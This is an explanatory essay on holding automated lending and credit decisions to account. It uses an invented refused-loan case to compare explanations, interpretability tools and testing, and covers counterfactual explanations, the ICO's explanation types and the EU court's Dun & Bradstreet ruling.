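# Explanations, interpretability and testing as ways to hold machine decisions to account

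## Who must answer for a machine's decision, and to whom

Banks, employers and courts use computer models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or release on bail. Like purely human decisions, these can be mistaken or unfair, and somebody then has to answer for them. Scholars in computer science, law and political science discuss this problem as one of accountability, but they don't yet share a vocabulary. In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) compared official guidelines and found that they used different terms for the same idea and also gave the same term different meanings.

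### A refused loan

In an invented case, a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 a year and $4,000 in the bank applies for a loan. A bank employee enters these details into a computer program, which returns a number, and the bank refuses the loan because the number is too high.

The program contains a model, which is a function learned from past cases that turns facts about a new case into a score or a decision. Each fact is called a feature, so age, income and account balance are three features here. Real lenders use more. *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring* (2024) lists occupation, marital status, education, card use and bill payments among the usual ones. The most complex model in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study of American consumer lending, used hundreds of features from credit reports.

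The model produces a score, in this case an estimate of the risk that the borrower will not repay. The bank lends only if the score is below a threshold, which is 0.5 in the loan scenario of *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanations under European data protection law. Suppose the 32-year-old's bank uses the same threshold and the score is 0.57. The score came from the model, but people at the bank chose the threshold. If they had set it at 0.6, the applicant would have received the loan. A complaint about the refusal may therefore concern the model's estimate or the bank's choice of threshold.

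A lender trains the model on the records of past borrowers, which show who repaid and who did not. The training procedure adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups reasonably well. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026), for example, used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% over twelve months, or roughly 3,000 bad loans. The way the model treats an applicant's figures comes from this training, and nobody at the bank writes down a rule that $4,000 is too little for a 32-year-old.

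This is one reason why a model can be opaque even to the people who built it. They chose the data and the procedure, and the procedure produced the rule. The other reason is size. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, counts such models as understandable to anyone with enough training. A gradient-boosted model is harder to understand. It computes a score from the sum of the numbers produced by many small decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no splits on the features (income above $42,000, balance below $5,000) that ends in one number. The fraud-detection model in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) has 87 features and 250 trees with up to six levels of splits. A tree of that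 depth can have 64 end points, so the model may hold 16,000 of these numbers, and 250 of them go into every score. The engineers can print them all but cannot tell from the printout why a particular payment looked suspicious.

A bank that uses a model like that may still have to give applicants a reason. India's central bank requires lenders to state in writing the main reason or reasons for a rejection, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks what a bank should write if its model has several hundred decision trees. The bank could name the feature that an approximation of the model ranks highest, name the change that would have reversed the decision, or have a loan officer compose a reason afterwards, but these reasons might not agree.

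Opacity is also partly a choice. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) found that readable models using only 10 features, 88.5% fewer than a gradient-boosted benchmark, performed comparably on data from the American platform Lending Club. The result comes from one dataset, and the researchers used an opaque model to pick the 10 features. Still, a bank that says its model is too complex to explain may have to justify using a complex model.

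### The actor and the forum

If the applicant thinks the refusal was wrong, the next questions are who owes an answer and what would count as one. Much recent work on algorithms borrows its definition of accountability from political science. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, described it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but the definition also fits a private lender fairly well. The bank is the actor, and the forum might be a court, a supervisory agency or, less formally, a newspaper.

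People also use "accountable" to praise organisations that are open and behave well. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* later distinguished this virtue from the mechanism by which a forum holds an actor to account. A bank can have the virtue without being subject to the mechanism, for instance if it publishes detailed reports about its lending but nobody has the standing to question them.

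The definition requires the actor to be under at least an informal obligation to give an account, so an account that the bank may give or withhold as it likes does not qualify. The account must go to a particular forum, which rules out a press campaign, and the forum must be able to question it. Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition should include the possibility of sanctions, and some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thought it should, because otherwise the actor merely provides information, but he chose the softer word "consequences" to include forums such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get complaints put right.

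Explaining a decision is different from justifying it. "Your score was 0.57 and our limit is 0.5" partly explains a refusal, but it does not justify the limit or the use of age as a feature. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that technical methods can show that a feature carries a large weight, but the reasons for giving it that weight come from the people who chose the data and trained the model.

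This is why the bank, not the model, is the actor here. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) reports a contrary argument by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that an artificial agent can itself be accountable, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Deleting a model may well be a good remedy, but it doesn't give anyone a justification for the decision. Lechterman also cites Helen Nissenbaum's older position that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology did without being to blame for it. On that view, the bank cannot excuse itself by saying that no employee intended the result.

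It may be less clear which organisation should answer, because the developer that builds a model and the deployer that uses it to make decisions are often separate companies. Within each company, several people handle a decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Courts and regulators commonly avoid it by holding the organisation responsible as a whole and leaving it to work out who did what.

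An Austrian dispute shows both the problem of many hands and the difference between information and accountability. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case, her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken European data protection law by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the company must do. Its judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), requires the company to describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.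 Handing over an algorithm does not meet that duty. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the company must also explain any discrepancy between the result of the profiling it actually carried out and the result it reported to her.

If the 32-year-old's bank published its whole model, the applicant would have a large file but no way to make the bank answer questions about it, and nobody to judge the answers. Bovens treats openness as a precondition of accountability but not as accountability itself, since it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Williams and colleagues cite a similar finding from computer science, that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. The Austrian customer got as far as she did because a court could order the company to supply the information she needed.

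Critics of the actor-and-forum picture mostly object to who gets to be the forum. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues that a pair of regulator and developer leaves out the people the system affects, and that the regulator's standards in such a pair tend to drift towards the company's. Lechterman cites a parallel from outside computing, where researchers found the World Bank highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly accountable to the people who live with its decisions. A lender could likewise satisfy its regulator while leaving applicants without a reply. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) proposes treating a person harmed through blameworthy action as almost always entitled to a place in the forum. O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) go further and consider the forum too narrow a metaphor for how people answer to one another. The criticism is fair,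 but the narrow view of the forum is useful in practice because it lets an outsider check whether anyone can question the lender and penalise it.

### The people who may ask

People who ask about a machine's decision want different things. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) proposes that anyone who calls a system interpretable should say to whom, and it sorts people into six roles. Creators own or build the system. Operators give it data and receive its output, and executors make the decision. Decision subjects are the people the decision is about, while data subjects are the people whose records trained the model. Examiners audit or investigate the system. One person can hold several roles.

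The applicant is a decision subject, and usually wants to know why the bank refused and what would change the decision, or whether there are grounds for a challenge. Most applicants have no technical training. Górski observes that explanations tend to give them either too little, such as a bare notice that an automated system was involved, or too much, such as formulas and weights with no link to their own situation. With a usable explanation, the applicant can correct a wrong figure, save more and reapply, or complain to someone with more power. The bank may not want to explain much. Tomsett and colleagues note the lender's fear that applicants who understand the system will game it. That fear is most justified when someone can change a feature without becoming a safer borrower, for example by borrowing from a relative to raise the account balance for a week. *The explanation dialogues*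 concedes that the interests of bank and customer may conflict, but assumes in its scenario that the bank's explanations are truthful.

The loan officer whom a customer would naturally ask about a decision may be the person least able to explain it. In the loan scenario of Tomsett and colleagues, senior employees set the rules and are the executors, while the officer who meets the customer only passes on the result. That officer needs an explanation simple enough to repeat to the customer. An officer with authority to overrule a score needs grounds for trusting or doubting that particular score before the decision goes out. Fraud analysts are in the same position, and *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* describes them as needing feature-level explanations that help them override the model quickly and correctly.

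The bank's engineers can see everything and understand most of it. They want to know where the model goes wrong so that they can fix it by retraining it or dropping a feature. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues borrow a distinction from software engineering. Developers mostly ask whether they have built the system correctly, while users and critics ask whether it was the right system to build. An engineer may be able to show that the model computes 0.57 exactly as designed and still have no view on whether a bank should lend that way.

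An auditor comes from outside the team, often long after the decision, with technical skill but only as much access as the bank or the law allows. The auditor will want to vary the inputs, for instance by giving the same applicant $6,000 in the bank, to see how sensitive the decision was. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the system must then respond as it would have at the time, which is costly if the model has since changed. If the bank has overwritten last year's model, the auditor cannot do this part of the audit. Auditors can also seldom enforce their recommendations. Bovens makes this point about public audit offices, which depend on parliaments to apply pressure.

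A regulator is concerned with the 32-year-old mainly as one of many applicants. It wants to know whether the bank's lending as a whole obeys the law, and it can call on technical staff and compel change. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, July 2025) describes such a case. The office alleged that the lender, Earnest Operations, had failed to test its models for unequal effects on different groups and had sent rejected applicants inaccurate notices of the reasons. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using two contested criteria and report regularly on its compliance. An applicant who received an inaccurate notice would have had little chance of spotting the error alone.

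Courts apply detailed legal standards, which is why Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind. A judge needs no training in machine learning but does need evidence that both sides can contest. This evidence must cover the individual refusal and sometimes, as McDermid and colleagues add, the model's overall pattern of decisions, if the claim is systematic bias. A court can also examine material that is withheld from the applicant. Under the Austrian ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may have.

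The journalist has the weakest claim on the bank's cooperation and usually works from the outside, using interviews, documents and refusals that readers send in. A journalist looks for a pattern that the public would care about. The only direct sanction is publicity, but it can be severe. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose public image and career were ruined by bad press. A story may also prompt a regulator to investigate.

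People do not keep to a single role. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes interviews in which people took up the viewpoints of roles other than their own, as a loan officer does when trying to imagine what the customer will ask. The roles are better treated as a list of questions than a list of people, and three tools are meant to answer those questions. An explanation tells the applicant plainly why this application failed. Interpretability tools help engineers and auditors understand how the model works inside. Testing means running the model on chosen or real cases and comparing its behaviour with a stated standard, so that a manager, regulator or court can judge whether the bank should be using it.

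## How explainability, interpretability and testing differ

People use explanations, interpretability tools and testing to answer different questions, and evidence that settles one question may be nearly useless for another. Each tool therefore needs a definition that covers the question it is meant to answer, who it is for, what evidence it produces and what counts as failure.

An explanation gives the reasons for a particular decision in terms that someone without technical training can understand. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, hold that it should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases were decided differently. A loan applicant doesn't have to follow the model's arithmetic to understand any of these answers, just as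 they don't have to know what happened in a loan officer's neurons to understand the officer's reasons. An explanation fails if it is false, for instance if the bank cites the applicant's account balance when age mattered most. It also fails if it is true but the applicant can't understand it or use it.

Interpretability is the degree to which a technically trained person can understand how a model works inside. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* reports one criterion, which is whether a well-informed person could consistently predict the model's outputs. Interpretability tools help by showing, for example, the weights in a formula, the splits in a tree or a curve of how the score responds to one feature. They fail when they mislead the auditor about the model. An auditor who believes that the score falls steadily as the balance rises, when it actually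 drops sharply at $5,000, will mispredict many scores. A tool hasn't failed just because the applicant can't read the curve.

Testing compares a system's behaviour with a stated standard. If a test shows that a model falls short, the test has worked. Testing fails when it leads people to the wrong verdict. For example, a bank might test its model on applications from an unusually good year, or use a standard that covers average error but ignores errors about young applicants.

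| | Explanation | Interpretability tools | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did the bank refuse this application? | How does the model turn age, income and balance into a score? | Is the model accurate and fair enough for the bank to use? |
| Audience | The applicant | The bank's engineers and outside auditors | Managers, regulators and courts |
| Evidence | "Your score was 0.57 and our limit is 0.5. The main reason was your balance of $4,000." | The splits that involve account balance, and a curve of the score as the balance rises | Default rates among accepted borrowers and refusal rates for different groups, compared with limits set in advance |
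| Failure | The balance was not the main reason, or the applicant cannot understand or use the answer | The curve misdescribes the model, so the auditor predicts its scores wrongly | The test cases differ from real applicants, or the standard omits an error that matters |

Good test results cannot replace an explanation. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, statistics may be the only way to detect some kinds of discrimination, because these show up only in aggregate, but statistics cannot establish blame or innocence in a particular decision. If the bank proves that its model wrongly refuses 8% of applicants, the 32-year-old still doesn't know whether this refusal was one of the mistakes. Explanations cannot replace testing either. The bank could send a thousand accurate letters naming a low balance as the reason, and nobody could tell from them whether people with low balances really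 default more often. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also discuss holding a system to account through mathematical proof, as with encryption, but this requires a problem that people can state completely in formal terms, which rules out deciding who deserves a loan.

A model can perform better in tests while becoming harder to interpret. projectvail's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* gives the example of the payments company Stripe, which used to detect fraud with models built on separate, nameable features. Stripe then developed a model that learns its own numerical representation of payments from billions of transactions. The detection rate rose from 59% to 97%, but nobody can now point to a feature such as "too many transactions" as the cause of a flag.

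How much this loss matters depends on the use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 37 experts on AI tools for cancer medicine that rated performance and generalisability as essential but explainability only as recommended. The panel reasoned that success in clinical trials can justify a tool without an explanation of every prediction. Innani and colleagues take a middle position and regard explainability as a strong contributor to trust, especially in high-stakes decisions. The panel's view is harder to apply to lending, because applicants in many places have a legal right to reasons, which a bank cannot provide by citing an accuracy figure.

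### The dispute over words

These definitions are not standard. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds the vocabulary still inconsistent, with some authors separating interpretability from explainability and others using the words interchangeably. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), distinguishes the terms but then says it will use them "loosely and interchangeably".

Specialists are similarly divided. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language-processing systems, and 7 of them considered "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeable. Yet 10 of the 15 connected explainability with a model's output or decision, and 10 connected interpretability with the model's inner workings. Even the 7 who considered the words interchangeable regarded explainability as the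 broader term. The sample is small, but it suggests that people who treat the words as synonyms may still see some difference between them.

Other authors reserve "interpretable" for models that are readable by design. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) quotes definitions from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its builders constrained its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with knowledge of the field. She calls a model explainable if someone has built a second model afterwards to explain it. The glossary in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) draws a similar line between "glass-box" models and methods that approximate a black box. On this usage, a credit model with 10 readable features can be interpretable, but one with 250 trees cannot, no matter how good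 the auditor's tools are.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nearly reverses the audiences in the table. Its *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, ties explainability to the mechanisms behind a system's operation and interpretability to the meaning of its output in light of the system's purpose. In NIST's shorthand, explainability answers "how" and interpretability answers "why".

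Broniatowski's report for NIST draws on experimental psychology to distinguish explanation from interpretation. People form both a detailed representation of what they see and a simple gist of what it means, and they prefer to base decisions on the gist. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, an explanation in Broniatowski's sense is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. In his example of a rejected rental applicant, the explanation would list the coefficients of a logistic regression, put in the applicant's figures and show that the result falls below the threshold. The interpretation would be that the applicant has no rental history and needs to build one. Broniatowski therefore considers explanations more suitable for technical staff and interpretations better for most users.

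Here, "explanation" means the reason given to the applicant and "interpretability" means technical understanding of the model. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, find much the same division in surveys and position papers, though they too call the literature inconsistent. The choice of labels matters less than it may seem, because under NIST's vocabulary the 32-year-old would still need a sentence about the account balance, not a list of coefficients, and the auditor would still need to see the trees.

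The labels matter when they appear in a law or a contract. A bank that has promised an "explainable" model might satisfy Rudin's definition by building an approximation of the model afterwards, or NIST's by writing a technical description of how the model works, and the applicant might never receive either. A safer law or contract would specify what the bank must produce and who must be able to use it.

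The terms as used here combine two differences, audience and scope. Applicants mostly ask about a single decision and engineers mostly ask about the whole model, but an engineer may want to trace one strange score, and an applicant may wonder how the bank scores people in general. Mittelstadt divides the subject by scope. He separates a model's functionality (its internal calculations) from its behaviour (its outputs), and counts the understanding of both as interpretability. When audience and scope conflict, audience is the better guide because it determines what counts as failure. For example, a table of 87 numbers is usable for an engineer tracing one score but not for an applicant.

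### Cases near the boundaries

Suppose the bank replaced its model with a points table. An applicant gets three points for a balance under $5,000, two for an age under 35 and one for an income under $60,000, and the bank refuses anyone with five points or more. The 32-year-old has six points, so the bank refuses the application. Anyone can work out why, and can see that another $1,000 in the account would bring the total down to three. The table is fully interpretable, and it comes close to being an explanation.

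The distinction still matters because the applicant has to find the relevant lines and add them up, which is easy with three lines and tedious with forty. Mittelstadt notes that a person can grasp a whole model only if it is fairly simple, with few features and few interactions. Broniatowski cites an experiment in which even a model with few features did not improve people's predictions and may have made them worse at correcting its mistakes, because it gave them too much information. A readable table also doesn't show whether people under 35 really default more often, which the bank would have to test against repayment records.

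A feature chart is harder to classify because its use depends on the reader. It shows feature attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each feature contributed to one output. The most common method for computing them is SHAP. An engineer who sees an unexpectedly long bar for age may check the training data. An applicant who sees the same bar learns that age counted, but not whether the bank was entitled to use it. A long bar for balance also doesn't show the applicant how much money would have been enough. The chart is therefore an interpretability tool, and it becomes an explanation only when somebody turns it into a statement the applicant can use.

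This takes work even inside banks. One finance professional interviewed by Evite and colleagues had shown a business team SHAP charts for a credit model, but said "the business would not understand it" because the team was used to regression coefficients. The interviewee then built a "translation layer" by hand, which sorted the features by whether their relation to the score was linear, inverse or complex. In *The explanation dialogues*, one participant found a SHAP chart "too difficult for me", and two others thought such charts might mislead. Some participants nevertheless thought that a chart could show customers where to inquire further, and that a customer might contest a decision without understanding the explanation.

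People with technical training can misread explanations too. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a study that gave people with and without a background in AI the same bare numbers to explain a machine's actions. Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have. Those with a background in AI associated numbers with logical thinking, even when they couldn't fully understand them. The others thought the machine must be intelligent because they couldn't understand the numbers.

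An auditor who varies the inputs may be using any of the three tools. Suppose the auditor resubmits the application with a balance of $6,000 and the score falls from 0.57 to 0.48. If the bank tells the applicant that $6,000 would have been enough, it is giving an explanation. If the auditor tries a hundred different balances and plots the scores, the curve is evidence about how the model works, though inferred from outside the model. Innani and colleagues note that such methods need no access to a model's internals and therefore work on a vendor's closed product. The auditor is running a test if the bank has a rule that a change of sex alone must never change a decision, and the auditor changes only the applicant's sex.

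The stated standard makes the difference in this last case. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that data scientists at financial institutions wanted to check how small changes to inputs affect outputs as part of internal audits, since an unexpectedly large jump can reveal an unstable model. "Unexpectedly large" is a weak standard until someone fixes a number in advance. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give a stronger example, in which an investigator changes only an applicant's race and checks whether the outcome changes. They argue that if race played an improper role, the law needs no further detail about the model, and the lender need not reveal its trade secrets.

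Language models add a newer complication because they can write reasons for their own decisions. If a lender asked one to assess the application, it might return a refusal with the sentence "The applicant's savings are too low for the amount requested." This explanation provides little insight into how the model works because, as projectvail argues, the same opaque process produces both the answer and the reasoning. It may also misstate what drove the decision, so the lender should treat it as possibly false until someone has tested it.

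A language model's explanation is easier to check when the language model only rewords the output of another tool. One person interviewed by Evite and colleagues used language models to make SHAP values "more humanly understandable", and another stressed the need for constant manual checking. The checker can at least compare the text with the original SHAP values, although these may themselves be a poor account of the model being explained.

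### Who uses the explanations

Researchers have often promoted explanation methods as a way to inform the people whom a model affects. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly 50 people from about 30 organisations to find out who was using these methods in practice. About 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the interviewers asked them where such tools might help. They asked the other 30 or so, who came from about 20 organisations, what their organisations had deployed, for whom and why. Around a third of this second group were executives, half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies.

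The main users were machine learning engineers, who wanted to debug their models. Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployments, and engineers were the audience in five. The other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None of the eight served the people the model made predictions about. Six used feature attributions, and no interviewee reported deploying a method that explained a model as a whole.

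One firm in the study helped financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. Before launch, risk analysts reviewed the attributions to check whether the model relied on the features a human would use. Customer-support staff could use them to tell someone, for example, that "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Applicants did not see the attributions directly, though the firm hoped to offer them eventually.

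The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Explanations often disagreed with the judgement of experts in the field, partly because models pick up correlations that have no causal basis. Some methods were too slow for immediate use, and some might have let outsiders reconstruct private data. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation took too long and mostly picked out extreme cases unlike the driver in question. Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations lacked a clear way of deciding why they wanted an explanation.

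The interviews took place before 2020, so they reflect early practice and don't show what lenders do now. Most organisations in the deployment group were members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably more interested in explanation than the average company. That makes the absence of affected people from the eight deployments more striking.

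Newer interviews suggest the same is true in the news industry. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations about the systems that recommend articles. None of the organisations reported using explainability algorithms for any purpose. Three had internal dashboards that helped them discuss the recommendations with editors, and most debugging was manual. One engineer recalled that only one person, a student, had asked about the system in the first year after launch. However, readers may not much care why they saw a particular article, and someone who has been refused a loan has a stronger reason to ask.

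The specialists Dhaini and colleagues interviewed were more concerned with outsiders. Their most common motive was to justify a model's outputs, often to win the trust of users and clients or to comply with regulations, although several also mentioned debugging. All 15 had used SHAP or a related method, LIME, and 11 said the methods they used did not meet their goals. Dhaini and colleagues asked about aims and satisfaction, so their results do not establish how often affected people received an explanation.

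In finance, the field closest to the refused-loan example, the audience for explanations seems to have widened. Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals, mostly in Europe, between April and November 2025. A consultant who certifies AI systems described giving the end user a deliberately simple reason, such as "no, because your balance is too low", and keeping more technical accounts of the earlier steps for developers and auditors. This division is close to the one in the table. Another interviewee, asked about priorities, said explainability was "for the regulator mostly".

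## Explanations for the person a decision affects

An explanation for a lay person has to let them act on the decision or object to it, as well as being easy to understand. Suppose a bank tells a loan applicant, "No, because your balance is too low." This is short, takes no training to understand, and concerns their application rather than the bank's lending in general, but the applicant still doesn't know how much money would have been enough or whom to ask for a review.

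*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from CERRE, a think tank whose members are European regulators and companies, describes a permanent trade-off between making an explanation complete and making it easy to understand. A bank can make an explanation more readable by leaving details out, but some readers may need those details. The report adds that disclosure duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, can turn into box-ticking. It recommends judging an explanation by what a particular reader must do with it, given their time, their expertise and what is at stake. By that standard, an accurate ten-page notice on how a bank scores people in general does little for someone the bank has just refused.

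### Reasons, changes and people to contact

A bank can explain a decision by listing the principal reasons for it, naming a change that would have reversed it, or describing how the bank reached it and who is responsible for it.

To draw up a list of principal reasons, the bank can rank the features by how much each raised the applicant's score and turn the top few into stock phrases. Suppose the average applicant scores 0.40, and a feature attribution method divides the 32-year-old's extra 0.17 among balance (+0.15), age (+0.04) and income (−0.02). The letter would list balance first and age second, and would omit income because it helped the applicant. Like a feature chart, the letter doesn't show how much the applicant would need to save.

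A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected loan applicant that they would have received the loan with $14,000 in their account instead of $4,000. It doesn't reveal that their age counted too. An explanation of process and responsibility tells them which data the bank used, whether an employee reviewed the case and who can review it again. An applicant who had $40,000, but whose balance was wrongly recorded as $4,000, needs this information more than advice on saving.

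In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), divides explanations more finely, into six types. The right-hand column applies them to the refused loan.

| Type | What it covers | What the bank might write |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in non-technical language | "The main reason was your account balance." |
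| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review | "Our credit review team can reconsider this decision within 14 days." |
| Data | Which data the organisation used, and how | "We used your age, your income and your balance on 1 March." |
| Fairness | Steps to avoid bias, and whether this person received equitable treatment | "We compare refusal rates for men and women every quarter." |
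| Safety and performance | Steps to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust | "We check our predictions against actual repayments every year." |
| Impact | Steps to consider and monitor effects on the person and on society | "We track whether people we refuse turn to costlier lenders." |

A counterfactual fits best under rationale, because the ICO expects a rationale explanation to help people challenge a decision or change their behaviour to get a better one. Most types of explanation have a process-based part about how the organisation designed and runs the system, and an outcome-based part about the particular decision. A data explanation, for example, covers how the bank collected and checked the records that trained the model, and the three figures it used for this applicant.

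The ICO doesn't expect every letter to cover all six types of explanation, which would make it long. The organisation chooses which to include, depending on the decision and the audience. For a refused loan, the rationale, the data and a contact for review seem the most urgent, because the applicant needs them to reapply, correct a figure or complain. The ICO wants the contact details to include how long a review will take and what the reviewer will consider, but a team's address is enough if no person is named. Statements about fairness and performance are harder to use. The ICO hopes they will increase people's confidence, but an applicant can't check them from a letter, and a statement such as "we test for bias" doesn't explain why the loan was refused.

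### How to find a counterfactual

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactuals as explanations for automated decisions under the GDPR, to help people understand a decision, contest it, and alter future ones. A bank, for example, can find a counterfactual by running its model on altered inputs, without describing the model's inner workings to anyone.

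The 32-year-old and the $14,000 come from an illustration in Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. The scores and distances below are invented too, to show the arithmetic. Call the applicant's features x, the model f and the threshold t, so that x is (32, $50,000, $4,000), f(x) is 0.57 and t is 0.5. The bank looks for the nearest input x′ that would have received the loan:

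minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < t

Here d is the distance between the real applicant and the altered one. Adding up the raw differences would be a poor measure of it, since one year of age would then count for as much as one dollar of income. A common solution is to divide each difference by the typical spread of that feature among applicants:

d(x, x′) = |change in age| / s(age) + |change in income| / s(income) + |change in balance| / s(balance)

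The spread s is often the median absolute deviation, which is the median gap between applicants' values and the middle value. Suppose it is 10 years for age and $20,000 each for income and balance. Suppose also that the model is stricter than the one the auditor tested earlier. A balance of $6,000 now lowers the score only to 0.55, and the smallest round figure that brings it below 0.5 is $14,000. The search might then find four candidates, each scoring 0.49.

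| Change to the application | Sum of scaled changes | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Age 36 instead of 32 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Balance $14,000 instead of $4,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Income $62,000 instead of $50,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Balance $9,000 and income $57,000 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The nearest candidate is the same applicant four years older, which is useless as advice. The bank can exclude it by requiring the search to keep age at 32. The nearest change is then a balance of $14,000, which the bank puts in the letter.

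That answer depends on the distance formula. The right-hand column uses straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. By this measure, the combined change is nearer (√(0.25² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.43), so a bank that used it would tell the applicant to save $5,000 and earn $7,000 more. Neither formula is the correct one, but adding up the changes tends to produce answers that alter only a few features, which suits a short letter. With 87 features, straight-line distance could lead the bank to ask for small changes to dozens of them.

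With three features, a program can try many combinations. With more features, it can minimise λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′), where y is a target score such as 0.49 and λ is a weight that the program raises until the score is close enough to the target. This works well for models whose scores change smoothly. The score of a tree-based model moves in jumps, so the program needs other search methods.

Choosing the restrictions requires judgement about people's lives. Nobody can become younger or undo a past default, but the bank also has to decide whether a 24% pay rise is realistic and, if postcode is a feature, whether to suggest moving house. Even $14,000 may take years to save. In Günther and colleagues' illustration, the applicant plans to save $5,000 a year and reach that amount at 34, but can't tell from a plain counterfactual whether the offer will still hold by then.

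Restricting which facts a counterfactual may change can help with one of the purposes Wachter and colleagues had in mind but hinder another. Learning that a 36-year-old would have got the loan doesn't help someone reapply, but it may be the most valuable fact for contesting the refusal, since it shows that age alone could have changed the result. A bank that removes age from the search to keep its advice practical also removes that evidence. It could avoid this by running the search with and without the restriction and reporting both answers. It should also settle the distance formula before it sees any results, because otherwise it could pick the least embarrassing counterfactual.

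### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Dun & Bradstreet told the Austrian customer who couldn't get a phone contract for €10 a month that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This explanation was short and easy to read, but it didn't show her how those data had produced her score. The company had also reported a good score to her, although its actual profiling treated her as unable to pay the €10.

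She spent years trying to get more information, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to disclose meaningful information, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret. It lost in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, then refused on the ground that the company had already told her enough, although the company had added nothing since losing. She challenged the refusal in Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the company should hand over.

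The expert's list included the customer's own data, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then referred the question to the Court of Justice.

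The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Its articles don't spell out a right to an explanation, though one of its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) mentions one. The EU's Court of Justice first compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions emphasise usefulness, the Romanian relevance, and the Spanish and Polish importance, while the German and English words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. It also reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly exercise their GDPR rights to express their view of it and contest it. The Court concluded that the law gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism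 and the result.

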